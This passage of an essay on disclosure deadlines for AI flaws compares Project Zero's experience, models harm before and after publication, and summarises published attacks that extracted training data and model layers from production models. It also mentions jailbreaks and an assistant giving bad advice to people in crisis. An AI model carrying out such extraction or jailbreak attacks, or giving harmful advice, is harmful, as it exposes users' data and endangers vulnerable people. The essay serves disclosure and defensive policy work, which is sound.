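Project Zero's experience comes closer to testing whether the threat of publication gets flaws fixed sooner. Before the team existed, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Its figures, updated in July 2025, show that vendors met the team's deadline for 95.5% of 2,131 flaws. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. The average time to fix flaws reported by Project Zero also fell from 80 days to 52 over three years,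 according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The deadline does not explain all of the gain, because security practice was improving in other ways during those years. Google also admits that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports as a special case, and the team knows that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. Some of the gain may therefore have come from vendors handling Project Zero's reports first.

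Anthropic's recent work shows how a shortage of maintainers can make disclosure deadlines hard to meet. As of 2 November 2026, its public dashboard listed 5,087 flaws disclosed to 680 open-source projects. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. The other 88% were not necessarily missed deadlines, because many of those reports may have been recent and some projects may have patched flaws without telling the company.

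Anthropic has also been slow to publish findings after its deadline passes. In June the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline and were still private. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on overdue severe flaws. This was kind to overworked volunteers, but vendors may take a new 30-day deadline less seriously if Anthropic often extended the old one.

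### Comparing the harm before and after publication

An example shows when a publication deadline helps. Suppose a few attackers already know about a flaw, so it does 1 unit of harm a day while it is private, and 10 units a day once it is public and unfixed. The harm stops when the developer fixes the flaw.

Without a deadline, the developer fixes the flaw on day 200. With a 90-day deadline, the fix has a 90% chance of coming on day 80 and a 10% chance of coming on day 120, after the flaw has been public for 30 days.

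| Case | Calculation | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline, fix on day 200 | 200 × 1 | 200 |
| Deadline met, fix on day 80 | 80 × 1 | 80 |
| Deadline missed, fix on day 120 | 90 × 1 + 30 × 10 | 390 |
| No fix within a year, flaw kept private | 365 × 1 | 365 |
| No fix within a year, published on day 90 | 90 × 1 + 275 × 10 | 2,840 |

The expected harm with the deadline is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 390 = 111, a little over half of the 200 expected without one. The deadline is very bad for users of the 10% of developers who miss it, but the reduction in harm to other users more than makes up for this. With these numbers, the deadline would reduce expected harm as long as fewer than about 39% of developers missed it.

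The result reverses when nobody can fix the flaw. Publication then only adds attackers, because it can't speed up a fix, and harm over the year rises from 365 to 2,840. This is the case for keeping some jailbreaks private for longer than 90 days. It also gives developers a reason to call a flaw unfixable, so the finder should ask for evidence of what the developer has tried.

The daily rates are invented, and harm would be higher if more attackers found the flaw on their own. If that raised the harm to 3 units a day while the flaw was private, the total without a deadline would rise to 600 units and the expected total with one to 273, so the advantage of a deadline would grow from 89 units to 327. Keeping the unfixable flaw secret would still do less harm than publishing it, 1,095 units against 3,020. The growing number of AI-assisted attackers is therefore a strong argument for deadlines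 on fixable flaws and a weaker one for publishing attacks that developers cannot stop.

The tenfold increase after publication is also uncertain. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that published but unpatched flaws attracted fewer attacks on average than patched ones. They also found that, allowing for time, attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly. Patching a flaw that had been secret caused a spike in attacks, which fits Project Zero's view that attackers can learn from a patch where to look. These results don't support a permanent tenfold increase. But they come from attacks on conventional software, where using a published flaw often takes skill, while anyone can copy a jailbreak prompt.

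So far the example has left out how users respond to publication. If some stop using the affected feature and this avoids a share *a* of the harm, the daily harm after publication is 10(1 − *a*). For the unfixable flaw, publishing on day 90 then does less harm than keeping it secret only if *a* is above 90%. Few warnings are that effective, although a company that can switch off the feature for all its staff might avoid that much of the harm.

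The result is very different for a flaw with no attacker, such as an assistant that gives bad advice to people in a mental-health crisis, because publishing the problem does not lead anyone to exploit it. The daily harm stays at 1 if users ignore the warning and falls if they heed it. If users avoid 40% of the harm after a warning, a year's total is 219 with publication on the first day, 255 with publication on day 90 and 365 if the flaw stays private. Transluce's decision to treat behavioural flaws separately is therefore sensible, and in many cases these flaws should have no embargo.

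### Two findings about production models

On 11 July 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and several universities found that it could make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data word for word. The team told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reported that about $200 of queries had produced more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, some of which contained people's contact details.

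The team published the method as well as the result, reasoning that open discussion would draw attention to the problem. In December the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to warn users that the request used in the attack might break OpenAI's terms. Blocking that request dealt with the known attack, but the researchers pointed out that the model had still memorised the data, so a different method might extract it.

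Some of the same researchers disclosed another attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* on 11 March 2024 (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). For under $20, they had recovered one complete layer from each of two smaller OpenAI models. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers, deleted the data afterwards and told every vulnerable service they knew of. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder.

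The team also worked out an internal dimension of a larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but left the number out of the paper at OpenAI's request. Three days later, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta published their own independent estimate in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The episode is a clear case of rediscovery in AI research, and OpenAI's request kept the number private for less than a week. Little was at stake, since the number was of commercial interest rather than dangerous.

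Both disclosures went fairly smoothly, and the researchers eventually published enough for others to study each attack. They had an advantage because many of them worked for Google, a large company with its own lawyers and security staff. Google also competes with OpenAI, although the second attack affected Google's models too. A student with one ChatGPT account could follow the same timetable but might find it harder to get a reply.

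### How much of the method to reveal

Researchers can publish a finding in stages. In July 2025, Project Zero announced that it would try naming the vendor, the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without any technical details (Willis, 2025). This was meant to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products and might otherwise hear of the fix late. An early notice could also help companies that build apps on someone else's AI model, and it would make a finding harder for the developer to suppress.

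Project Zero often publishes demonstration code when its disclosure deadline passes. The team argues that defenders can use the code to check a fix, while attackers would need substantial extra work to use it because it usually exploits only one flaw in the chain needed for a real attack. This argument is persuasive for many software flaws but weak for a universal jailbreak, which may already be a complete attack.

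ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be open by default but withhold test questions with dangerous content, techniques that would help attackers, and questions that developers might use to train their models. (ISED is the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute.) The paper suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the developer, who may need all of it to fix the flaw.

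Transluce makes similar exceptions. For example, it may withhold instructions for making dangerous weapons and some of its attack prompts. The withheld prompts can show whether a developer's fix works beyond the examples in the report.

Withholding part of the method makes a result harder to replicate, but a security firm that keeps its prompts secret can still publish harmless details such as the number of attempts. ISED Canada also wants evaluators to report their uncertainty, and publishing a confidence interval doesn't help an attacker. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so it may be no worse than a model that scores 87.

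A firm that keeps its prompts private can still have a second evaluator check its finding. It could give the prompts in confidence to a government institute or a competitor, which would rerun a random sample and publish whether it got a similar rate. Readers would still have to trust someone, but not only the firm that made the claim. If a finding might lead people to abandon a product or a government to restrict it, readers should not take the number seriously without this check.

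Some findings also need to stay secret longer than others. A jailbreak prompt stops being dangerous once it no longer works on any widely used model, so its finder should be free to publish it at that point, unless it contains hazardous information itself. That may take years for downloadable models, because nobody can recall the old copies. Test questions lose their value once published, whether or not the developer has fixed anything. ISED Canada notes that developers can generate new training material from published questions, so evaluators may have to keep a large share of their questions private. They could publish old questions when they replace the set, so that others can check past results.

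### Developers who retaliate, and agreements that override the policy

Transluce may decline to give advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers well and protects Transluce from legal threats before it publishes.

But that pressure may harm users. In the worked example, publishing a fixable attack on the first day would cause 300 units of harm even if the developer fixed it within 30 days, compared with 80 if the developer had notice and met the deadline. Transluce could avoid much of this harm by sending the report through CERT/CC, which would warn the developer without giving it control over the publication date. Publishing without notice does users little harm when the flaw doesn't involve an attacker, as with bad advice.

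The exception for binding agreements matters more to readers, because Transluce may accept non-disclosure terms to get deeper access to a model, and these can prevent it from following its own policy. It promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as such terms allow. Its agreement with OpenAI, for example, bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The 60-day promise is therefore least reliable for tests of systems that nobody else can examine. Transluce could list the agreements that override its policy and when each restriction ends, so that readers would know which kinds of results might be withheld.

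Developers can choose to loosen these agreements. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the rules of Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model to find software flaws. Quartz (2026) reports that partners previously had to keep their findings within the programme, but may now share them with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards.

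### What data would settle the right embargo

The most important missing number is how often attackers find an AI flaw while it is still under embargo. Mayersen's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero* describes a study of more than 4,300 software vulnerabilities, 15% to 20% of which were discovered independently at least twice within a year. For Android, the figure was 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days. Those numbers date from before AI models could do much of the searching. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, which suggests that rediscovery has become more common, though the increase may only reflect many people running the same AI tools on the same products.

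Bounty programmes could publish data on how often AI flaws are rediscovered, giving the dates of the first report and any later independent reports for each jailbreak technique. If a tenth of techniques reappeared within 90 days, a long embargo would be reasonable for those that are hard to fix, but if half reappeared within two weeks, it would mostly hide the flaw from the public.

Developers of hosted models can get better evidence than this by searching their own logs. After learning of a new jailbreak, a developer could count how often people used it each day before the report, during the embargo and after publication. Those counts would replace the invented rates of 1 and 10 with measured ones, at least for that product. A software vendor can rarely do this, since most attacks happen on its customers' machines. The developer would have a stake in the result, so an outside auditor should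 check the count.

For flaws that don't involve an attacker, the useful measurement is what users do after a warning. A developer or independent researcher could compare how often people used the affected feature before and after publication, and survey a sample of them to find out whether they had heard about the problem.

Project Zero's timetable will soon provide evidence on how long deadlines need to be. The deadline will shrink from 90 days to 60 and then to 30, and the team plans to keep recording whether vendors have fixed each flaw. If the share of missed deadlines hardly rises, vendors had been using more time than they needed. However, AI tools for writing patches will improve over the same months, which could also affect the result. Randomly assigning deadlines of 30, 60 or 90 days to comparable flaws would solve that problem, and an AI evaluator could start with flaws that carry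 little risk if the developer misses the deadline.
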